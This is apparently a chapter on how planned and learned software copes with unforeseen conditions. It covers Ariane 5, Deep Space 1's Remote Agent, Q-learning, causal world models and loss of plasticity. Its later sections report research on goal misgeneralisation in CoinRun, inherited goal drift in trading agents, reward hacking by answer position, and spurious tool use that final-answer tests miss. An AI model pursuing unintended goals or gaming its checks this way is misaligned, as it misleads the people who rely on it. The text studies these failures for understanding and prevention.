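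No finite list states everything that must hold for an action to work. McCarthy discusses this as the qualification problem in *Circumscription*, using the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can add many more requirements, until the rule for using the boat is almost impossible to apply, and "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

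McCarthy's proposal is to replace the list with a single general condition: a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it. For the robot, the corresponding rule would be:

If nothing prevents the drive from a to b in situation s, the drive brings the robot to b.

The software then needs a way to conclude that nothing prevents the drive. Circumscription provides one by assuming that nothing prevents it except what the known facts imply. More exactly, a conclusion follows if it is true in every interpretation where all the known facts hold and "prevents" applies to as little as possible. Like a default, the conclusion can be withdrawn when a new fact is added, such as a report of a barrier.

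This is close to the closed-world assumption, but it avoids the contradiction that assumption produces when the facilities office announces that either the east or the west corridor will be shut. McCarthy's example of the same form yields an "either/or" conclusion, which here would be that only the east or only the west corridor is shut. That conclusion is consistent, but the robot still has to find out which corridor is shut.

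Circumscription lets software act on an incomplete list of requirements, but it doesn't supply the missing ones. McCarthy remarks that it works as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention the text mentions everything relevant, but only as a "rule of conjecture" in real life. That convention doesn't hold in a hospital corridor, so software working there may face requirements that nobody listed.

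### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the inquiry board chaired by Lions (1996) traces the loss to software that had no purpose during the flight.

The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. Their software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, this let controllers quickly restart a countdown halted in its last seconds, without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch preparation was different, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have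 the same software.

The alignment code calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold at most 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion produced an error.

Engineers had considered this type of error beforehand and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, reasoning that these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, for which that reasoning was correct on Ariane 4's flight path but not on Ariane 5's.

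The error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup can take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as if it were flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. When its measurement is wrong, a feedback controller creates a real deviation by correcting the measured one.

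Engineers had tested the rocket extensively, but they had never tested the real unit on a simulated Ariane 5 flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave the flight path out of the unit's specification, and full-flight simulations used software models in place of the units. Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. When investigators ran the software with data from the actual flight, the failure happened again.

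Ariane 5 is sometimes an awkward example for arguments about open environments, because its designers knew the planned flight path and didn't need to foresee anything strange. The failure came from an assumption that the code depended on but did not record. Lions found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected, and he thinks the volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers. The program had worked correctly for years, and it became wrong without any change to that part of the code because the rocket changed.

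The inquiry board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check the range of values each variable can take. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the programme would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop processors from shutting down when they detect a fault, and test the units' electronics on real flight paths.

### Planning from a model

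A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. Its designers describe the possible states and actions, including what each action requires and changes. The search procedure can be general, so the same one can plan deliveries or solve puzzles.

In a well-known puzzle that McCarthy discusses, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries there. Saul Amarel represented each state with three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The initial state is 331 and the goal is 000. Of the 32 possible triples, 20 are safe.

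From 331, the boat can take one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. The first two choices leave missionaries outnumbered on the starting bank, so the planner discards them. Suppose it next examines the state after one of each has crossed, which is 220. Sending the cannibal back would leave two missionaries with three cannibals, and sending both back would return to the start. The only useful move is to send the missionary back, which gives 321. By continuing in this way and backing up whenever it reaches a dead end, the planner can find McCarthy's solution of eleven crossings:

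331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000

For the delivery robot, the state could include the robot's location, the sample's location and which passages are open. The action "drive from a to b" requires the robot to be at a and the passage to be open, and it changes the robot's location to b. Riding the lift is another action, with its own requirements and effects. The goal is any state in which the sample is at the laboratory. Before the trip, the search produces the direct route. When the robot reaches the barrier, the software marks the corridor as shut and repeats the search from the robot's current position.

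To make the detour possible, the designers only had to state, once, that driving along a passage requires it to be open. The large number of combinations still matters, since the planner could waste hours on irrelevant states, but it does not have to visit them all. Designers usually add heuristics, rules of thumb about which states to examine first, such as those closest to the laboratory. (Whether a new search is worth its time is a second-order decision, and a basic planner simply searches whenever its plan fails.)

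### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology, to software called the Remote Agent, which made its own plans. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) describes the practice the Remote Agent was meant to replace, in which a large, highly skilled team on the ground wrote detailed sequences of timed commands and checked each sequence against every known constraint.

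Controllers gave the Remote Agent goals instead. The mission file described in *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) held only two: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner worked out the rest from its model. To determine the orbit, the spacecraft had to photograph certain asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for a list of them. The camera had to point at each asteroid, so the planner scheduled turns. The model also contained constraints, for example that the engine draws 2,416 watts and that the spacecraft has to hold a constant direction while the engine fires. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

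A second component, the executive, broke the planned tasks into commands and sent them. A third, called Livingstone, compared the commands and sensor readings with a model of the hardware to infer what state each device was in. If a device failed, Livingstone suggested a repair that would let the plan continue. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby mode and requested a new plan. In one of the simulated faults, the camera's power switch was stuck on. After several attempts to turn the camera off failed, the planner produced a new plan that left it on.

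The experiment began on Monday 17 May. The team was soon alarmed to see the planner's search follow a different path from the one they had seen on the ground. This happened because a file of asteroid targets differed between the spacecraft and the test computer. The planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of their critics' objections to autonomy.

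At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy and most of the software was still running, but the plan had stopped advancing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain the fault. Two tasks in the executive ran at the same time and sent each other signals. One of them repeatedly did the following:

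1. Check a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived.
2. If none had, go to sleep until the next signal.
3. On waking, send a signal to the other task.

In flight, a signal arrived just after the check and before the task went to sleep, so the task missed it. The other task would send nothing more until it received a signal itself, so each waited for the other, which is called a deadlock. The programmers should have made the check and the sleep a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

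Engineers could diagnose the problem from the ground because the Remote Agent transmitted a record of each significant event, including messages between its components. From this record, they ruled out both an aborted plan and a failure to send just one command. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information, then ended the run. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the error. They wrote a correction, but the project decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run.

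The team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight, and it ran on Friday. This time a message about the engine got lost before it reached the Remote Agent, and Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the real one, but the mismatch did no harm. The first run had met an estimated 70% of the experiment's objectives, and the second met the rest.

Remote Agent met every objective, but the objectives were demonstrations, such as making a plan on board and replanning after a failure, and the faults were simulated. A few days of flight could show that a planner can run a spacecraft, but not how often it would fail over years. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" that did not pave the way for later autonomous missions as intended.

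The deadlock was an ordinary programming error in the code that carried out plans, and the plan itself was sound. The error had thousands of chances to appear on the ground and never did. The planner was hard to test for a different reason: it could face an enormous number of situations, and the team had to choose which ones to test. Their tests covered every pair of parameter values, but missed a failure that depended on a combination of three: how long the engine took to start, how long a turn took, and when the next period for taking pictures began. The team had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

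Late in the project, the team tried a better way of testing the two-day scenario, in which the spacecraft might need a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. They identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at and around them, rather than sampling start times at random. The tests uncovered two new bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of start times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case. Bernard and colleagues argue that one can predict the software's behaviour within certain bounds, as with conventional fault protection. They concede that those bounds were difficult to state because no method yet existed for describing how the software would behave in novel situations.

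### What fixed programs do well

Many tasks don't need a planner. A lift door that reopens when something blocks it only has to respond to a few conditions, so computing a new plan each time would have no benefit. Fixed rules can also handle more demanding work. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, counts it among the major discoveries of artificial intelligence that carefully tailored sets of rigid rules can perform subtle reasoning.

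An engineer can read the robot's finite-state machine in a minute and see that the robot can leave the calling state only when its path is clear. Checking larger programs requires a tool such as a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, including every order in which simultaneous tasks can take their steps, and reports any state that breaks a stated requirement. Ordinary tests try only the orders that happen to occur when they run.

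Havelund and colleagues used a model checker on part of the Remote Agent's executive in 1997, two years before the flight. They found five errors, one of which had the same form as the later deadlock. The code that failed in space was in another part of the executive, written after the check. After the flight, the group set out to find the error themselves. Without knowing where it was, some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines over a weekend, and others built a model of them. The model checker reported the deadlock. The group had the advantage of having seen a similar error, but the result is still a good reason to check this kind of code exhaustively.

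The check took seconds, but in 1997 the group spent about twelve person-weeks preparing for it by turning roughly 3,000 lines of program into a 500-line model small enough to explore. They simplified by hand and did not prove that the model preserved every error, so the program could still have contained errors even if the check had found none. A proof also holds only under its assumptions. For example, someone could have correctly proved that Ariane's number conversion never overflows on an Ariane 4 flight path, but that proof would not have applied to Ariane 5.

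Designers can combine the two approaches by putting a simple fixed program in charge of a complicated one. On Deep Space 1, a small manager program handled all communication between the Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. Controllers or the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down with a single command, and the shutdown mechanism needed no knowledge of asteroids or engines. Nayak and colleagues think this control was important in persuading the project to allow the experiment.

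### What the model leaves out

McCarthy imagines giving the missionaries puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter, then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. Amarel's three digits cannot represent a bridge or a leak, so a planner that searches all the safe states will never find the bridge, and it will return the same eleven crossings whether or not the boat leaks.

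Replanning helps only if the model can represent what went wrong. If the model cannot record wet resin on the floor, every new search from the same position returns the same plan. A designer can have the robot call a porter after the third failed attempt. This is sensible, but it is a fixed rule that someone had to think of, and it doesn't add any information about the floor to the model.

Livingstone's designers partly allowed for such gaps. Their model of a power switch included the modes on, off, stuck on and stuck off, plus an "unknown" mode for any other behaviour. The software could therefore detect that a device had failed in an unlisted way, but could not work out a specific repair. The designers modelled only normal operation for the main power buses, because they considered a failure too unlikely and too fatal to include. If a bus had failed, Livingstone would presumably have had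 to attribute the symptoms to another component.

A plan can also work exactly as the model predicts and still do damage. Suppose the robot's model records passages and travel times but not what the rooms are for, and the quickest detour runs through an isolation ward. The robot delivers the sample with twenty minutes to spare. Every observation matches the model's predictions, so nothing prompts the planner to search for another route, and it will send the robot through the ward again the next time the corridor is shut.

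## Learning from data and experience

When a system learns its behaviour, people write an objective, which scores what the system does, and a training procedure, which adjusts numbers called parameters to improve the score. These parameters then determine how the system behaves. For example, a robot can learn to stay out of an isolation ward that nobody marked on its map if driving through the ward lowered its score during training.

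The designers choose only the general form of the policy. Today it is usually a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths (weights) are the parameters.

A steering policy can be trained by supervised learning on camera images, each paired with the command a human driver gave. The objective is to minimize the gap between the policy's command and the driver's. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect that gap, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that narrows it, and repeats this millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers to copy, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over time.

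### One update at the closed corridor

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α controls how far one experience moves the estimate.

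Suppose the delivery robot is leaving the ward, and its value for taking the usual corridor is 5. It drives in, meets the barrier and receives a reward of −1 for the lost time. The best action from there has a value of 2. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the update goes as follows:

1. This trip suggests a value of −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8.
2. The old estimate was too high by 5 − 0.8 = 4.2.
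3. The new value is 5 − 0.1 × 4.2 = 4.58.

If the basement route has a value of 4, the robot will still choose the corridor next time. It switches to the basement only after two more bad trips lower the corridor's value to 4.20 and then 3.86. A planner would have marked the corridor as shut after one trip, but the Q-learner has no entry for barriers. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe this kind of learner as "model-free" because it tracks how its situation has correlated with reward without predicting specific outcomes. That saves a lot of computation, but when the crew removes the barrier, the corridor's value stays at 3.86 because the robot no longer goes there. Designers therefore usually make such agents try a seemingly worse action now and then.

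A table of values would be far too large for a hospital with thirty doors, so designers use a neural network to estimate the values instead. One update then changes the estimates for many similar situations. A bad trip down one corridor can therefore make the robot avoid similar corridors, which may or may not be desirable.

### Three processes called learning

"Learning" can mean training before use, updating during use, or adjusting to the current input. These differ in what lasting changes, if any, they make to the system.

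When training ends before use, the parameters stay fixed. A robot trained this way that meets the barrier on Monday will respond to the same observations in the same way on Tuesday. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that in almost all applications of neural networks, developers switch learning off before use. This includes large language models, whose weights developers freeze before release.

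A system that updates its parameters during use keeps each change until later updates overwrite it. The Q-learning robot works this way if it keeps learning in service, and the European Commission uses "adaptiveness" to mean this kind of change. Herd and colleagues argue that such learning can alter a system's effective goals as well as its skills. A system with the goal of protecting pets might come to classify cows as pets, which would change its behavior but not its stated goal. They call this representation drift. They support their argument with reasoning and comparisons with people, not experiments.

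When a model adjusts to its current input, its parameters stay the same. If a language model's input includes a porter's message that the east corridor is shut, the model can propose another route. The effect disappears once the message is gone, unless the surrounding software saves the text and supplies it again. Such adjustment can also do harm. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated stock-trading task. When the input contained a record of a weaker agent straying from its goal, several otherwise steady models strayed too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

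Language models deployed in 2026 usually seem to have frozen parameters and adjust through their input. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) still treats continued learning as a frontier, one that might let coding agents adapt to a new codebase without relying entirely on long prompts. It is harder to say how many other kinds of systems, such as recommenders, keep updating after deployment. Dohare and colleagues report that when developers want a network to absorb a lot of new data, they most often discard it and train a new one on the old and new data together.

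### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. The hospital may close corridors more often than it used to, or a new floor polish may make the wheels slip. Some shift is almost certain in an open environment, because developers cannot list every possible situation and so cannot collect training examples for them all.

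Suppose a yellow sign always stood next to a closed corridor in the training data. A policy that turns around at yellow signs would do well until a cleaner left one beside an open corridor. To avoid this mistake, the robot would need to learn that closing a corridor causes a sign to appear, but putting out a sign does not close the corridor. A causal model records such facts as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and the probability of each effect given its causes.

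Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent which adapts well enough to a wide range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best achievable score. If regret is zero under every shift in the range, the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score. If regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to choose well under these shifts.

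The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment. Choosing a corridor does not shut it, but most of what a robot does changes what it meets next. Richens and Everitt use this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and the reference list of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) includes a follow-up paper that extends the result "even under mediation", that is, to decisions that do affect the environment.
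- Each shift changes individual variables directly, or is a random mixture of such changes. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here it must also know when nobody tells it about the shift.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, and no exact numerical coincidence hides a variable's influence.

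The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. For example, suppose the robot must choose between two corridors before it sets out. Taking the east corridor saves ten minutes if it is open and adds twenty if it is shut. If p is the probability that it is shut, the expected saving in minutes is 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p, so the robot should go east only if p is below 1/3. A researcher who does not know p tells the robot that she will shut the corridor with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The overall chance of a closure is then q + (1 − q)p. She raises q gradually, and the robot switches to the west corridor at q = 1/6. The overall chance of a closure at that point is 1/3, so 1/6 + (5/6)p = 1/3 and p = 0.2.

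The researcher can then find causes by repeating the test while she sets another variable, such as whether cleaners are at work. If the switching point moves, cleaning affects closures. If cleaning and closures tend to coincide only because both happen at night, the switching point stays the same. With enough of these tests, she can fill in the whole diagram.

### From new conditions to new goals

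Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the approach to agents that act over many steps and can pursue many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every such goal. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

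√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that can carry out longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurate models. An agent that pursues only the next outcome need not have learned a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

The proof again uses forced choices. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the agent repeats an action and must aim for either exactly r or exactly r + 1 successes. Suppose the robot calls a lift nine times, and each call works with probability p. Seven successes are more likely than six only if p is above 0.7, and eight are more likely than seven only if p is above 0.8. An agent that chooses seven over both six and eight therefore shows that p is between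 0.7 and 0.8.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything and that choose partly at random.

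None of this shows that a particular hospital robot has a causal model. The theorems assume an agent that already performs well across a wide range of shifts or goals, and many real systems don't. Lu and colleagues prove that any imperfect agent does arbitrarily badly, compared with the best agent, on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify the agent's model one transition at a time. A robot's model might be accurate for the lifts but useless for the basement.

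Even a competent agent can lack knowledge of rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, a perfect agent and n = 51, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent's policy may be consistent with a model in which the event never happens. The 2024 theorem also does not cover shifts that introduce a new kind of variable, such as wet resin for a robot whose training never included it. Richens and colleagues note that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

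People also use "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, so a manufacturer's claim that its robot has a world model may have little to do with these results.

### Networks that stop learning

A neural network that keeps learning in order to handle distribution shift can lose its ability to learn. Psychologists found this problem, called loss of plasticity, around 2000, and Dohare and colleagues showed how serious it is for modern methods. A network that has lost plasticity learns new material badly, which is different from forgetting, in which a network does worse on old material.

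Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 categories allow about half a million pairs, so the tasks could keep changing without becoming harder. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse.

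In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the ant's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after twenty million steps it failed in every episode.

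Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, a method that resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. The method preserved plasticity for as long as they ran it. The problem is therefore not inherent in neural networks, though it affects the standard ways of training them.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested how continued training affects language models' ability to learn a new language, using models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, starting with English, with five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. All of the models eventually got worse,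 the smallest straight after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh.

Doubling the number of parameters delayed the decline by a factor of about 1.8. If the trend continues, a model with a billion parameters would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was much milder than the collapse in the 2024 experiments, and today's largest models are far beyond the tested range, so these results are a weak basis for predictions about them. The three smallest models also declined when the languages were mixed evenly throughout training, which suggests that abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. None of the internal changes the researchers measured fully explained the loss.

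### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When conditions differ from those in training, a learned policy may stop working, like a robot that spins in front of a barrier. It may also keep its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

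The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

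The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to learn one instead of the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A hospital robot could have the same problem if every delivery in its training went to a laboratory at the end of a corridor.

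The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises the experiment by saying that the agent went to the coin's original location. A further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests a slightly different goal. They made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent heading for the wall, or for the coin's usual place beside it, should have stopped there, but this one went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the software that estimates how good each situation is gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses the agent's actions.

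More varied training helps a great deal. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate: moving right and reaching the coin. Designers of a system for an open environment would have to guess which features of the training data happen to occur together, and in a hospital, most features would be harder to tell apart than "right" and "coin".

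It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a different set of mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours, some with one goal and others with two in succession, and tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects.

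Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairings they had held back. Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Two agents that learned the same goals in a different order could end up with quite different preferences. This matters for modern AI systems because developers train them in several stages, though a maze with two objects is a very simple stand-in for that process.

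Similar errors occur in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on a biased answer key learned to choose answers by their position. Further training on unbiased data reversed this unevenly. Examples in the prompt can also cause such errors without further training. The post *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* mentions that the language model Gopher asked users redundant questions after seeing a few examples of the task.

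Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label on the factual questions. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, up from 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it) because the agent could ignore what it found. Tests that check only final answers would miss the unnecessary searches.

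Tags associated with code had no comparable effect. During training, the agent had improved greatly on the factual questions but barely on the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent picks up a false cue for a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two tools and one training set, but it fits CoinRun, where the agent also had to be competent before it could pursue the wrong goal. The researchers removed the effect by having another language model judge each use of a tool and subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever that model judged the use unnecessary.

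### Is a frozen network just another fixed program?

A trained network with frozen parameters can reasonably be described as a fixed program. It is a mathematical function, and if it does not choose at random, the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can copy it exactly and repeat a test a year later. Freezing the parameters also prevents the gradual changes that come with learning in use.

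A language model with frozen parameters can still adapt its behaviour to its current input, although the function it computes stays the same.

A more important difference is that no one specified the trained agent's responses. The scripted robot's programmers wrote "stop and wait two minutes", and anyone can find that line. Langosco and colleagues wrote a reward for coins, chose a learning algorithm and generated levels, but none of these included the instruction "go right". They had to use a permeable wall to work out that "go right" described the behaviour better than "go to the wall". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that developers cannot fully predict or control how a trained model will behave.

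A planner's designers don't specify its route in advance either, but they do write down a model and a goal, and they can check any route against them. The CoinRun reward did not determine the agent's behaviour in the same way. Changing 2% of the levels produced markedly different behaviour, even though the reward and the algorithm stayed the same.

The boundary is not sharp. Suppose engineers used training data only to set k, the number that determines how strongly the wall-following robot steers. People would still have specified nearly everything about its behaviour, and anyone could read the resulting formula. A network with millions of parameters is at the other end of the range. (Why people find those parameters so hard to read is a separate problem.)

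This difference affects how failures can be corrected. After the loss of Ariane 5, engineers could trace the failure to a particular number conversion and switch off the function that contained it. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right was not written in a line of code that anyone could delete. The researchers changed the training levels and trained new agents. Anyone who had tested an old agent's skill at avoiding obstacles would have had to repeat the test on the new one.

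## Second-order decisions about thinking, replanning and goals

The CoinRun agent could not correct its own mistake, but some systems can change how they work while in use. The delivery robot at the closed corridor, for example, may be able to choose how long to search for a route and whether to give up on the sample. These are second-order decisions, or decisions about how to decide.

### Strategies for avoiding decisions

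The term "second-order decision" comes from Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, a working paper about how people and institutions avoid weighing up every choice they face. In their sense, someone makes a second-order decision by choosing a strategy in advance that removes an ordinary decision or makes it easier. For example, a person who always pays cash for bills under $50 doesn't have to decide how to pay each one.

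The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had earlier written about second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has one. If she bans cigarettes outright to avoid arguing with herself every evening, she has made a second-order decision, which she could do even if she didn't mind the craving. Frankfurt thought that only humans seem to have second-order desires. A second-order decision requires less, since a robot can stop searching after a minute whether or not it wants anything.

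In a later version of the essay, Sunstein (2023) suggests choosing the strategy with the lowest total of decision costs and error costs, though he warns that no single scale measures them all. He sorts the strategies by when the thinking happens. Several of them have a counterpart in the delivery robot:

| Strategy | Thinking in advance | Thinking on the spot | The robot's version |
|---|---|---|---|
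| Rule | Much | Little | Wait two minutes, then take the second corridor |
| Presumption | Much | Little | Treat a corridor as open until a sensor shows otherwise |
| Picking | Little | Little | Turn left or right at random |
| Small steps | Little | Little | Drive as far as the lift, look around, then choose again |
| Delegation | Little | Much, but by someone else | Call a porter |

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that a presumption differs from a rule with exceptions when information is missing. A robot with the rule "take the east corridor except when it is shut" cannot apply it until it knows whether the corridor is shut. If it instead presumes that the corridor is open, it can set off and find out.

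All of these are strategies that someone adopts beforehand. Machines can also make second-order decisions during a task, such as stopping a search that is taking too long, so the term is useful for both kinds of decision.

### The homeostat

The homeostat, which Ashby describes in *Design for a Brain* (1952), is one of the simplest machines that change their own way of responding. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet. Depending on the direction and strength of each connection, these currents either return the magnets to the centre whenever somebody pushes them aside or drive them outwards faster and faster.

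This first loop is an ordinary feedback controller. Ashby added a second loop that changes the settings of the first. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a switch starts stepping through 25 positions. Each position connects the unit differently, using values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations of settings.

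In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so the current pushed the magnet outwards. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons (the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll). If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make rolls worse at first, but once the roll was large enough, it would change its settings until it reached one that levelled the plane.

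The same arrangement would help the robot that keeps 0.5 metres from a wall by steering at the angle θ = k(d − 0.5). If somebody wired the steering motor backwards, a positive k would turn the robot away from the wall when it was too far away. A second loop could pick a new k at random whenever the distance reached one metre. If half the available values were negative, the loop would need two picks on average to find one that worked.

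Ashby also tested the machine on complications that nobody had thought of until after he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, went through more settings, and found a combination that was stable with the fibre in place. Not having to foresee such changes or work out the right response is an advantage in an open environment, although this example is tiny. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

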